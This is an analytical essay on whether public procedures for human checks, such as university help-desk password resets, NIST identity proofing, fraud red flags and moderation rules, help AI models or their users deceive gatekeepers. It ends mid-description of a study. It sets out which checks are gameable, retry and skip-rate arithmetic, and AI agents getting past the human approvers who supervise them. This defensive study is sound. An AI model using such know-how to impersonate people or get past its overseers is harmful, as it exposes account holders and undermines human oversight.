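# Published human procedures as an attack surface: can AI models use them to get past human checks?

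## Human checks, their published procedures, and what an attacker could gain from them

Someone at Northwestern University who has lost access to their account can phone or email the university's IT service desk and ask for a new password. Whoever gets the new password gets the account, so the agent must first verify the requester's identity. Northwestern IT's *Changes to the Remote Identity Verification Process* publicly describes the procedure the desk adopted on 11 April 2024. The agent first sends a prompt to a device that the account holder has registered with Duo, a login-security service, and a person who confirms the prompt gets help with the reset. If that fails, the agent holds a video call and checks the person's face and an identity document. If the video check also fails, the person may try again later, or the agent either refers the case to the university's information security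 office or asks two security questions, picked at random from those the account holder set up earlier. Northwestern planned to drop the questions in July 2024.

The agent in this example is a gatekeeper, a person whose decision a request must pass. Other gatekeepers include a bank's fraud analyst, a moderator who decides whether a post stays up, a journal editor and a manager who approves a payment. Each of them staffs a human-in-the-loop check, where the process stops until a person has judged the request. Northwestern's web page is a published procedure, a publicly readable text about what a gatekeeper should look for, ask or do. The attacker is anyone who wants the gatekeeper to grant a request that should be refused, such as a stranger who phones and claims to be a professor.

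AI models learn from web text, and many can also search the web, so pages like Northwestern's are available to them. A model, or a person using one, could use such pages to get past the gatekeeper. Experiments can measure how much knowing the procedure helps by comparing pass rates (the share of illegitimate requests that a check lets through) between attackers who know it and otherwise equal attackers who do not.

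### What gatekeepers' procedures look like in public

Other university help desks are just as open about how they check identity. Under OU IT's *Identity Verification Requirements*, callers to the University of Oklahoma's help desk have had to give a PIN since April 2025. Those without one send in a photograph of themselves holding an identity card or come to the desk, and in rare cases staff arrange a video call instead. In *New ID Verification Policy for Password Reset*, Heeschen (2025) announced that Carleton College would reset passwords only in person or by video because of a rise in social engineering (deceiving people into granting access, money or information). The announcement also made public that students must come in person unless they are away from campus or in medical isolation.

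The Federal Trade Commission's *Identity Theft Rules* (2022), better known as the Red Flags Rule, require US firms that lend money or hold consumer accounts to write a programme for detecting identity theft, have their board or a senior manager approve it, and update it periodically. A supplement lists 26 illustrative warning signs in five groups: alerts from credit bureaus, suspicious documents, suspicious personal details, odd account activity, and notice from victims or the police. Examples include a photograph that does not resemble the applicant, a dead person's Social Security number, a phone number that also appeared on a fraudulent application, and a request for a new card soon after a change of address. Firms may pick from these signs or ignore them. UCLA's *Possible “Red Flags” as Identified by the Federal Trade Commission*, which reprints the list as part of a university policy,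 warns that the flags "are not a checklist". Someone who has studied the list therefore knows what fraud desks generally look for, but not which signs a particular lender uses or how many it takes to stop an application, because those details are in the lender's own programme.

The published procedure for identity checks is much more detailed. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A; Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025) is the current guideline on proving identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies that other organisations may adopt. NIST (2025) released the full suite of guidelines after almost four years of work, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. The guideline divides a check into three steps. The provider works out which single person the applicant claims to be, confirms that the documents and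 details are genuine, and then confirms that they belong to the applicant. The guideline also describes two kinds of gatekeeper. A proofing agent attends sessions and makes limited judgements, such as whether someone has altered a driving licence. A trusted referee has extra training and handles applicants who cannot meet the ordinary requirements, such as those who lack the documents or have recently changed their name.

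In 2018, Facebook published the internal guidelines that its reviewers, then more than 7,500 people, used to decide what to remove (Bickert, 2018, *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*). Bickert argued that publication would help users understand where the company drew the line and let outside experts criticise it. The public standards, in Bickert's words, "closely mirror our internal guidelines". Each section of Meta's current *Community Standards* states the policy's aim, then lists what the company forbids and what reviewers can judge only with further information or context.

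### Criteria, thresholds, sequence and secrets

To say that a procedure is public is imprecise, because a procedure can reveal four different things, and organisations treat them differently.

Criteria are the features a gatekeeper looks for. Organisations usually publish them because honest applicants need to know which documents to bring, and honest users need to know what they may post. Public criteria make gaming possible, which means meeting a test's criteria without having the property the test is meant to detect. They also leave room for judgement. Meta may remove a post with ambiguous wording if the context makes the violation clear, and may leave up a post that breaks its rules if it is newsworthy, after weighing the public interest against the risk of harm. A reader can't predict the result of that weighing from the published criteria alone.

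Practice is mixed on whether to publish thresholds, such as the number of violations that triggers a penalty. In *Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2018), Facebook openly refused to disclose how many strikes (recorded violations) lead to a block or a ban: "We don't want people to game the system". The company now publishes some of these numbers. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, for most violations, seven strikes bring a one-day ban on posting, eight bring three days, nine bring a week, and ten or more bring thirty days. Meta's *Counting strikes* adds that strikes expire after a year and that, for most violations, the company does not count posts over ninety days old. Meta still does not publish the number of strikes that leads to permanent loss of an account, and says only that this follows continued violations after repeated warnings.

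In identity proofing, by contrast, numerical limits are routinely public. Temoshok and colleagues require that automated face comparison wrongly match at most one pair in 10,000, and that software inspecting identity documents accept no more than one fraudulent document in ten. The Red Flags Rule mostly avoids numbers, using phrases such as a "material increase" in credit use or an "unusually large number" of applicants at one address. Its one firm period is at least thirty days after a cardholder's change of address. During that time, the Federal Trade Commission bars the issuer from sending an additional or replacement card until it has alerted the cardholder at the old address or through another agreed channel, or has otherwise assessed whether the change is valid.

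Organisations often publish the steps of a check, and the exceptions to them, when applicants have to follow them. All three universities publish theirs. Providers of identity checks under the NIST guideline must tell the public that trusted referees exist and how to reach them, because homeless applicants and victims of identity theft can't use an exception they don't know about. Exceptions replace the usual evidence with other evidence and more human judgement, which is why they help honest people and also interest attackers. Temoshok and colleagues try to limit the damage by requiring the alternative routes to give comparable assurance overall. They also require a provider to show its detailed procedures to the organisations that rely on it, and say it should give the public a summary.

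The secret is something only the right person is supposed to have, such as a PIN, the answer to a security question, or a code sent to a registered phone. No organisation publishes it, but the rest of the procedure can be public without revealing it. Anyone can read in the NIST guideline that a confirmation code has at least six random digits, expires within ten minutes if sent by phone, and stops working once used. Someone who knows all this still has only a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a six-digit code on a single try.

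Knowledge-based verification, in which the gatekeeper asks for facts the person should know, is weaker than it looks because relatives, data brokers and thieves may also know those facts. Temoshok and colleagues forbid it as a way of verifying identity, though a provider may still use it within a wider fraud programme. Refusals can also reveal information. An applicant who learns that a particular number did not match the record has learned something about the record, so they also advise providers to explain how to resolve a failure without revealing the specific cause. For video sessions, they add random requests by staff, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. Staff choose these requests during the check, so an outsider who knows that one will come still cannot know which.

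### Procedure knowledge among the other ingredients of an attack

Real attacks rarely rely on knowledge of a procedure alone. In a joint warning about the criminal group Scattered Spider, the FBI, the US government's cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies (2025) describe callers who first find out what a password reset involves, then collect personal details about an employee, and then impersonate the employee to persuade the help desk to reset the password. The success of such an attack does not by itself show how much the procedural knowledge, the personal data and the impersonation each contributed. The callers also learned the steps by telephone, which suggests that taking down a web page would not have kept them from finding out.

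Knowing the procedure may be worth little by itself, as the Northwestern desk illustrates. A stranger who has memorised all three tiers still lacks the registered device, the face on the identity card and the answers to the questions. Someone who had the answers would not need to have seen the page, because the agent would ask the questions anyway. In a live check, the gatekeeper discloses much of the procedure by carrying it out. Prior knowledge should matter more where an attacker has to prepare evidence in advance or gets only one attempt. The NIST guideline's catalogue of threats fits this reading, since it lists false documents, stolen identities, deception of applicants and forged video, but not familiarity with the procedure.

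### Five links between a public text and a wrong decision

A model can fully exploit a published procedure to get past a human check only if it has the text, can apply it to a case, can predict what the gatekeeper will decide, can produce a request that games the test, and faces a gatekeeper who actually follows the procedure.

Having the text is the easiest of these to grant. *Policy-as-Prompt*, a study of moderation from researchers at Spotify (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), explains that language models get their knowledge from training on web text. A model with a search tool can also fetch what it did not memorise. Memory alone is less dependable, because procedures change. For example, a model trained only on text written before April 2025 may not know about the PIN that Oklahoma's desk introduced that month. A model will normally have internal documents only if someone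 leaks them or gives it access.

Models also apply written policies to individual cases, and companies rely on them to do so. Platforms used to automate these decisions by having people label thousands of examples and training a separate model on the labels. Palla and colleagues describe how a general-purpose model can instead take the policy as an instruction and judge posts directly. They found that changing paragraphs to bullet points could alter a model's decisions, and that models often missed implicit cues that human readers catch. Those observations date from February 2025 or earlier, and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have improved a great deal since, so these faults offer little reassurance now.

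Predicting a reviewer's decision is harder than applying the written rule, because a tired reviewer can give a different answer from the one the rule requires. Palla and colleagues note that human annotators working from the same guidelines disagree with one another, which limits how well anyone can predict an individual's decisions. They also note that platforms commonly compare a model's decisions with human ones to test whether the model applies their policy as intended. An outside attacker usually has the text of the policy and a handful of results, far fewer decisions than the platform has.

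Whether a model can produce a request that games a human check depends on what the request consists of. A model can repeatedly redraft a post, an application letter or a written justification against the criteria. A help-desk check requires a device, a document or a face. Generative AI can help forge some of this evidence, but it does not give the attacker a registered phone. Temoshok and colleagues warn that attackers feed forged images and video into remote sessions to deceive both the software and the proofing agent.

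The last link is the gatekeeper's conduct. Bickert attributed most of Facebook's moderation mistakes to human fallibility, and only some to unclear policy. Sometimes an organisation loses track of its own rules. In 2021, a user's appeal to Facebook's Oversight Board revealed that moderators were not applying an internal rule because the company had misplaced it. The rule had never been in the public standards. Departures from the written procedure can help or hinder an attacker. If an agent skips the check, the attacker gets in, but would have done so without reading the procedure. An agent who goes beyond the procedure, for example by ringing the professor's department because something sounded wrong, can stop a request that met every written criterion.

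### People with models, models alone, and the cost of reading

The five links apply differently to a person who uses a model and to a model that acts by itself. A person has a voice, a phone and perhaps stolen data, and can notice when the model has misread a rule, so the model need only do part of the work, such as summarising the procedure or drafting the request. A model acting on its own has to manage every step, including contact with the gatekeeper. If it is an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, the gatekeeper may be an approver whose job is to supervise it. An experiment in which people do better with a model's help is therefore weak evidence about models acting alone, and vice versa.

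AI reduces the work of reading many procedures, combining them and applying them all at once. The texts were already public, and a patient fraudster could always have read the NIST guideline and the help pages of a hundred universities. Palla and colleagues describe how platforms can now swap in a revised policy without labelling data or training a new model, and attackers can save the same work. Temoshok and colleagues similarly treat AI in general as a tool with which attackers carry out or scale up familiar threats, not as a separate kind of threat.

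When reading procedures takes little effort, approaches that rarely work become more dangerous. An approach that would work at one help desk in 200 is not worth finding for someone who must study each desk by hand, but it may be for someone whose software compares all 200 procedures overnight. Human checks limit this somewhat, because each attempt still takes up an agent's time and gives that agent a chance to notice the deception. Heeschen reported that Carleton's staff had already stopped several attempts to impersonate faculty that year before the college tightened its rules.

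## Theory: when knowing a check helps someone pass it

Cryptographers design their systems on the assumption that the enemy knows how they work. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy stole the whole system. Claude Shannon later put the assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Only the key has to be secret, and it is a piece of data that the users can change. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, compares this to the lock on a house, which a thief may understand and still be unable to open without the right key.

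Pavlovic attributes the preference for secret keys to how much harder it is to find a key than to discover a mechanism, which reverse engineering usually reveals. A help desk's mechanism is even easier to discover, as the Scattered Spider callers showed. Keys are also easier to replace. A desk can issue a new PIN in minutes, but changing its procedure requires writing a new one and retraining everybody.

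### What plays the part of the key

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a human check should hold up even if the attacker has read the whole procedure, so its security depends on what the attacker still lacks. At the Northwestern desk, the attacker lacks the registered device and the account holder's face. In a callback, where the gatekeeper ends the contact and calls the account holder on a number already on file, the attacker lacks that person's phone. In NIST's video sessions, the attacker lacks advance knowledge of the random requests, which staff make up on the spot.

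Some procedures have no key. A moderator judges a post by its wording and context, and a manager who approves payments on the strength of a written justification has little evidence beyond what the requester wrote. Pavlovic gives the example of a child-proof lock, which usually has no key and works only because toddlers don't understand the mechanism. Similarly, someone who knows the moderator's criteria can get past the check, unless the criteria are hard to meet dishonestly.

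A lender's fraud desk falls in between. Its thresholds are secret, but they make poor keys. The same thresholds apply to every applicant, every analyst may know them, and the lender can't simply replace them if they leak, because they also determine which honest customers get a loan.

### Secrecy against first and later attacks

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004), a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, asked when publishing the details of a defence makes it stronger. Computer scientists say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". These slogans seem to contradict each other, and Swire's model describes when each is likely to be right. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model semi-mathematical because it ranks factors as high or low without attaching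 numbers. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire (2001), explains the reasoning with a pit covered in leaves. The first trespasser falls in. Anyone who survives or watches will walk around the pit next time, and may tell others where it is. How much secrecy helps therefore depends on whether attackers come back, how much they learn, and whether they share it. Swire reduces these to a single factor, the extent to which each attack is still a first attack. A defender can make attacks more like first attacks again by continually filling in old pits and digging new ones at random. A hidden camera doesn't need to be moved like this, because trespassers don't see it working and so learn little from walking past it.

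By these standards, a help desk gains little from hiding its steps. Calling takes little effort, callers learn from the agent's questions what they need to provide, and criminal groups can share what they learn. Hiding a fraud desk's thresholds should work better, since an applicant who receives a refusal with no explanation doesn't learn which warning sign caused it. AI helps the attacker because, if one program makes all the attempts, it can record every result and use it in later attempts.

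Openness can also make a defence stronger over time, because outsiders find flaws and the owner comes under pressure to fix them. Park and Park (2026) model this argument as a game in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. Hackers choose whether to examine an open system at no cost or a closed one at cost k. The first to find a flaw wins that system, and each hacker's chance of winning is their skill weight divided by the combined weight of everyone examining the same system. Honest hackers report the flaw, while malicious hackers exploit or sell it, which usually pays more.

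A hacker will pay the cost k to examine the closed system only if the improvement in their chance of winning, multiplied by the value of a flaw to them, exceeds k. Suppose k is 1, and a flaw is worth 10 to a malicious hacker and 2 to an honest one. The malicious hacker then moves to the closed system if it improves their chance by more than 0.1, but the honest one moves only if the improvement is more than 0.5. Between those figures, only malicious hackers examine the closed system, so they are more likely to be first to find its flaws. Park and Park prove that malicious hackers are also more likely to win closed systems than open ones in larger games, provided that enough hackers take part, very large rewards are more common among malicious hackers, and at least some honest hackers can examine open systems for free.

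The result only partly applies to human procedures, because it concerns flaws that someone can find and fix. A reset procedure that accepts a date of birth as proof of identity has such a flaw, and any reader can point it out. But no fix will stop dishonest people from writing posts that meet a moderator's criteria. Honest outsiders are also less able to test a help desk than a program, since testing a help desk means lying to its staff.

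Even for software, openness helps attackers at first. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of software flaws, found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full public disclosure than after limited disclosure. According to a summary on an LSE blog, the total number of attacks was about the same because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, which the summary attributes to faster countermeasures. A help desk that has to rewrite its procedure and retrain its staff may not respond as quickly as a software company issuing a patch.

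Pavlovic argues for keeping some things secret. Kerckhoffs's principle treats security like a card game in which players hide their hands but know one another's habits and preferences. In Pavlovic's view, real attackers and defenders don't know what kind of opponent they face, and either side can gain by studying the other and making itself harder to study. In a toy game that illustrates this, two players with equal forces push against each other's borders, and the attacker surrounds the defender and can see where the defence is thin. A defender who only pushes back keeps losing ground, but one who gives up a little territory as bait and watches how the attacker takes it wins in the long run. Pavlovic concedes that the model is crude and that its attacker takes every bait, and warns that profiling opponents produces false positives.

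Pavlovic also argues that an attacker who can read all of a system's code must still devise an attack, which can be hard even when the finished attack is easy to carry out. AI weakens this protection by making attacks easier to devise. Park and Park note that AI tools have made finding software vulnerabilities far more efficient and opened the work to more people. Working out how the exceptions in a long written procedure fit together is similar work.

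### What skipped checks do to the value of knowledge

So far the gatekeeper has always carried out the check. Real staff sometimes don't, and this changes how much an attacker gains by knowing the procedure. Let s be the skip rate, the share of cases in which staff do not carry out the check they were told to carry out. Let p be the chance that an illegitimate request passes when they do. The attacker gets in whenever staff skip the check, and with probability p the rest of the time, so the pass rate is

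s + (1 − s)p.

Suppose p is 0.6 for attackers who know the procedure and 0.2 for otherwise equal attackers who don't. The value of knowing the procedure is the difference between their pass rates, (1 − s) × 0.4. For a callback, suppose p is 0.02 for both, since reading about callbacks doesn't give anyone the account holder's phone. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Skip rate | Pass rate, procedure known | Pass rate, procedure unknown | Value of knowing it | Pass rate for a callback, known or not |
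|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Knowing a check's procedure helps an attacker most when staff follow it diligently, and not at all when they never check. If an experiment finds no benefit from this knowledge, the check could therefore be strong, or hardly anyone could be performing it. Pass rates distinguish the two cases, because attackers who know the procedure and those who don't will both have low pass rates if the check is strong and high ones if it is rarely performed.

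Secrecy and diligence also reinforce each other. The desk in the middle row has a public procedure and a pass rate of 0.80. Hiding the procedure would lower the rate to 0.60, and so would getting staff to stop skipping the check. Doing both would lower it to 0.20, a bigger drop than the two separate drops combined. With a callback, secrecy doesn't help, and ending the skipping alone lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.02.

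### What it costs to meet the criteria

Where a check has criteria but no key, p depends largely on how much effort or money it takes to meet the criteria dishonestly. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard model. A player called the Jury chooses a rule for sorting people. A Contestant who knows the rule can change their data before the Jury applies it, and does so if the favourable decision is worth more to them than the effort or money required. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant as they were before the change, so it needs a rule that stays accurate after people react to it.

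For example, a lender might want to approve everyone whose true score is at least 60 out of 100. Approval is worth $500 to an applicant, and each faked point costs $50. Applicants can afford to fake up to ten points, so a published threshold of 60 lets in people with a true score as low as 50. The lender can correct for this by publishing a threshold of 70, which someone with a true score of 60 can just reach. If faking a point costs $25, the threshold has to be 80. At $10 it would have to be 110, which is off the scale, so no threshold can separate applicants with a true score of at least 60 from the rest.

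The higher thresholds also cost honest people money. With the threshold at 80, an applicant whose true score is 75 deserves the loan but must spend $125 on faking to get it. For a wide class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for finding rules whose error is arbitrarily close to the theoretical minimum. But even the best rule can make many mistakes when faking is cheap, and language models make it cheaper to fake anything that consists of words.

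People who change what they submit in response to a rule may be meeting it or gaming it. An author who reads a journal's checklist can run the missing control experiment, which improves the paper, or falsely claim to have run it, which games the check. The journal wants the first, but either could raise acceptances, so a test of whether public criteria are dangerous has to look at what people changed. A password reset is simpler because preparation can't turn an impostor into the account holder.

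### Hiding the rule

Hiding a rule to stop people from gaming it can lead to more prediction errors than publishing it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who can't see the rule, so they try to learn it and game what they have learned. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the prediction error with a hidden rule minus the error with a published one, where the designer has built both rules to withstand gaming. It gives a condition under which this difference is always positive, so the designer does better to publish.

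The lender example shows how secrecy can backfire. Suppose the lender keeps its threshold of 70 secret, and an applicant with a true score of 65 guesses that it is 60. The applicant adds no points and is refused, even though the lender wanted to approve them, because the lender chose 70 expecting applicants to know the threshold and add points to reach it.

Economists disagree about how often firms benefit from keeping their algorithms secret. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by making its algorithm transparent. Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, reaches the opposite result for algorithms that keep learning from customers who adapt to them. Such an algorithm eventually learns the most profitable policy only when customers can't observe its inputs. Neither result is a good guide to a help desk, because most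 of the users and customers in these models have legitimate business with the firm, while an impostor has no legitimate claim for the desk to recognize.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, consider a worker who has two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. Under a transparent pay scheme, the worker concentrates on the easier task. If the employer conceals which task will count for more, a worker who dislikes risk spreads effort over both. The worker then bears more risk, but in some environments the opaque scheme still does better than any transparent one. Applied to a fraud desk, this suggests that applicants who don't know which documents the analyst will examine must get all of them right. But the mechanism depends on the applicant disliking risk, and a refusal matters much less to a fraudster who files hundreds of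 applications than to an honest family with one mortgage application.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming are overblown, and that people can game decision rules in only a narrow range of situations, even when an organisation discloses a lot. They ask how closely the measured features track what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can alter those features, and whether the alterations lead to wrong decisions. By these criteria, a written justification for a payment is easy to game because it tracks the real need for the payment loosely, anyone can rewrite it, and a good rewrite can get a bad payment approved. Control of a registered phone is harder to game because it tracks identity closely and is hard to fake.

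Organisations also have self-interested reasons for secrecy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that concerns about gaming can mask self-serving behaviour. In a 2001 draft, Swire expected government agencies and companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society. Facebook's later reversal on some of its strike limits suggests that claims that secrecy is needed to prevent gaming deserve some doubt.

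### Random checks and callers with little to lose

An organisation that lacks the resources to check every request thoroughly can check a random sample. It can even announce the rate, because the random draw serves as the key, so an attacker still won't know whether a particular request will be checked.

The rate needed to deter attackers follows from a simple inspection game. An attacker gains g if nobody checks the request and loses c if someone does, assuming for now that a check always catches the attacker. If the organisation checks a share q of requests, the attacker expects to make

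(1 − q)g − qc.

The attacker's expected gain falls to zero when the share of requests checked, q, equals g/(g + c), where g is the gain from succeeding and c is the loss from being caught. Above that rate, the attacker expects to lose. For a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $4,000, the rate is 0.2, so checking one request in five is enough. An employee who files false expense claims might face a loss of that size, because they could lose their job if caught. An anonymous caller may lose only some time and a disposable phone number. If that loss comes to $50, the required rate is 1,000/1,050, or about 0.95, and the organisation might as well check everyone.

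Imperfect checks make deterrence harder. If a check catches only 80% of attackers, the organisation has to check a quarter of the employee's claims instead of a fifth. To deter the anonymous caller, it would have to check 119% of calls, so even checking every call would not be enough. A callback that catches 98% of attackers would deter the caller if staff never skipped it. If they skip just 5% of callbacks, the chance of stopping the caller drops to 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, which is too low to deter the caller.

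The organisation's own incentives cause a further problem. Suppose a check costs it $5 in staff time and a successful attack costs it $1,000. Checks then pay for themselves only if more than one request in 200 is illegitimate. When the checks work and attacks become rarer than that, a manager sees staff spending time on checks that find nothing and has a reason to cut them. Attacks then become profitable again. In the equilibrium of this game, one request in 200 is an attack. Heavier penalties don't change that share, and only lower the rate of checking that keeps attackers indifferent between attacking and not. The organisation can do better by committing in advance to a checking rate high enough to deter attacks, and keeping to it when attacks are rare.

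### Trying again, and learning from each try

A caller who loses little by failing can also call again. If a check stops 80% of attempts, and ten attempts are independent and nobody links them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. If the check stops 98%, the chance is about 0.18. Against the weaker check, the caller fails four times on average for each success. If each failure costs $50 and each success brings in $1,000, the caller loses an average of $200 on failures for every $1,000 gained.

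A desk that links attempts and freezes an account's resets after three failures limits the attacker's chance of success on that account to 0.49, although the freeze doesn't protect other accounts or other organisations. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which can make its estimate too high or too low. An attacker with one badly forged document will probably fail with it every time, so ten tries help less than the formula suggests. They help more if the attacker learns from each refusal.

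Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, worked out how much such learning could undermine a secret rule. They studied the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced in 1999. CAPS compared passengers with a secret profile and flagged roughly the 3–8% on each flight with the highest threat scores, along with a few people chosen at random. Flagged passengers went through extra searches or questioning, so they knew the system had picked them. A hostile group could therefore send its members on harmless flights, note whom CAPS ignored, and use those people for the attack, without learning what was in the profile.

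Chakrabarti and Strauss compared two ways of giving 8% of passengers a thorough search. They assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time. If staff choose all 8% at random, the chance of catching the attacker is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92, or 29%. If a profile selects 6% and staff choose the other 2% at random, the chance is higher than 29% only when the profile is more than 6% likely to flag the attacker. A group that has tested a member on an unlimited number of flights can reduce that likelihood to zero, and the chance of catching the attacker then falls to 26%.

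No group can make unlimited test flights, so the simulations used smaller numbers of them, with 7,000 attacks for each setting and 75 other passengers on every test flight. After four test flights without a flag, profiling did worse than random selection, and after six the profile did not help at all. This hardly depended on how good the profile was. It held when attackers averaged a score of 50 out of 100 and other passengers averaged 30, and also when the averages were 70 and 20.

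The gap between 29% and 26% is small and depends on catch rates that Chakrabarti and Strauss chose arbitrarily. They also assumed a profile that stays the same between flights and a group with varied enough members. The more useful finding is that a secret rule easily lost its benefit when everyone could see its results. Strengthening the screening every passenger went through made a larger difference. Raising its catch rate from 25% to 40%, with the thorough searches still random, lifted the total catch rate to 42.8%.

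Carnival Booth also weakens the earlier argument for hiding a fraud desk's thresholds. An applicant who is refused once learns little, but someone who submits many varied applications can work out the thresholds from which ones pass. The thresholds stay hidden only if the lender notices that the applications come from the same person, or if each application is expensive to make.

### Predictions, and what they assume about staff

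Together, the models predict that giving attackers the procedure will help them most where a request consists of text and staff apply the criteria faithfully. It should help less at a desk where staff often skip the check, even though such a desk is easier to get past. It should hardly help against a callback or a registered device. Announcing how often random checks happen should not help attackers at all, provided the selection is random.

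These predictions treat the gatekeeper almost like a machine. Hardt and colleagues' Jury applies its rule to everyone alike, and CAPS was software. The pass-rate formula allows for human lapses but assumes they are equally likely whoever is calling. A caller who knows the procedure may be able to cause a lapse, for instance by sounding so familiar with the routine that the agent skips the callback. Suppose staff skip the callback for 30% of callers who know the procedure and 10% of those who don't. With p at 0.02 for both groups, the pass rates are 0.31 and 0.12, so knowing the procedure raises the pass rate by about 0.20, whereas the formula would predict no gain if lapses were equally likely for both groups.

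Staff may also depart from the model in a way that lowers the pass rate for callers who know the procedure. For example, an experienced agent may grow suspicious of a caller who has every answer ready before hearing the question. People also find it harder than software does to select calls at random. Agents who decide for themselves which calls to check may favour quiet hours or callers with unfamiliar accents, and an attacker can learn that pattern as easily as a written rule.

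## Experiments that give a model the gatekeepers' own rules

If the theory is right, a published procedure should help a model most against a gatekeeper who reads a text and compares it with written criteria. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) came close to testing this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired people to pick out AI-written articles, collected the clues those people relied on, and gave the clues to a model with instructions to get past a reader who used them.

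Other work bears separately on whether models know the rules, can apply them and can predict how people will decide.

### Reciting a rule and applying it

Outsiders can watch models use a gatekeeper's rules on Wikipedia, because the rules and most of the submissions are public. Newcomers can send a draft to a volunteer reviewer, who accepts or declines it under published guidelines such as notability (roughly, whether a subject has had enough independent coverage to deserve an article). In August 2025, volunteers published Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a field guide to undisclosed AI text with many real examples. One is a draft biography submitted in October 2025 with a note to the reviewer. The note cited the guidelines on sources, living people and notability by their abbreviations, then listed the posts and achievements that supposedly satisfied them. In June 2026, someone pasted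 a chatbot's reply into the box where editors describe their changes. The reply praised a sentence claiming that the subject met the biography guideline: "you're speaking their language and daring them to argue with it".

These models could turn Wikipedia's rules into an argument aimed at the reviewer, but the argument backfired. Human newcomers rarely write such notes, and the guide's editors now treat one as a sign that a model wrote the draft and that the reviewer should decline it. The notes applied the written rule on notability but didn't match how people normally talk to reviewers. The examples all come from cases that editors caught, so they can't show how often someone used the guidelines more discreetly and succeeded.

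*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) mentions gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI built to apply written policies. The model returns a label and an explanation for each post, but its labels may not match what people would decide.

### Predicting how people will judge

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared AI moderation with human judgement on slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed. These slurs are hard to moderate because the same word can express pride or contempt, depending on who uses it and how. Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four systems that companies and research institutes had built for moderation. The test set was 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had labelled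 each post.

Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community's majority label by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The eight systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. On the slur reclaimed within Black communities, almost every score was below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, and only after they had added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions.

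The definitions had mixed effects. Chance and Chang scored each system on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reclaimed posts a system finds with how often it is right when it calls a post reclaimed. Definitions raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems and lowered it for two. The other two accept no such instructions. ShieldGemma, a moderation system, improved from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang told it that reclaimed language was not a violation, but it had become more lenient in general, giving lower violation scores to derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones. The systems that explained their decisions began to repeat the wording of the definitions, whichever way they decided.

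Someone who used one of these systems to check whether a post would offend the community would often get the wrong answer. The result is weaker evidence about moderators, because the labels came from community members, whom the dataset's creators had asked to assume that each author belonged to the community. A paid moderator has a company policy to follow and may know nothing about the author. Three of the moderation systems return only a flag or a score, which Chance and Chang had to translate into "reclaimed" or "derogatory", and that translation may account for some of the disagreement. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all date from 2024, and a current frontier model may do considerably better.

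Neumann and colleagues give reasons to expect a gap even with better models. Moderators discuss difficult cases with one another, users appeal, norms shift, and a word can mean different things in two communities. A policy pasted into a model's instructions contains none of this. The researchers report no experiment and write about how communities govern themselves, but the same gap would hinder an attacker who has only the written rules.

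This protection would weaken if platforms handed decisions to models. Neumann and colleagues expect that communities may reword their rules to suit the AI that applies them, in which case the written rules would be closer to the whole check. They also report that some moderators would rather not disclose the instructions they give a model, because they fear disclosure would make the instructions easier to circumvent.

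### A guidebook made from the readers' own clues

Russell and colleagues studied a different kind of gatekeeper, a reader who decides whether a person or a model wrote an article. They collected human-written non-fiction of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each article, a model wrote a counterpart from the title, subtitle, publication name and a target length. There were five batches, each with 30 human and 30 AI articles.

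The readers were freelancers who earned $2 an article. For each article, they gave a verdict, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their verdict. They received no training and never learned which verdicts were wrong.

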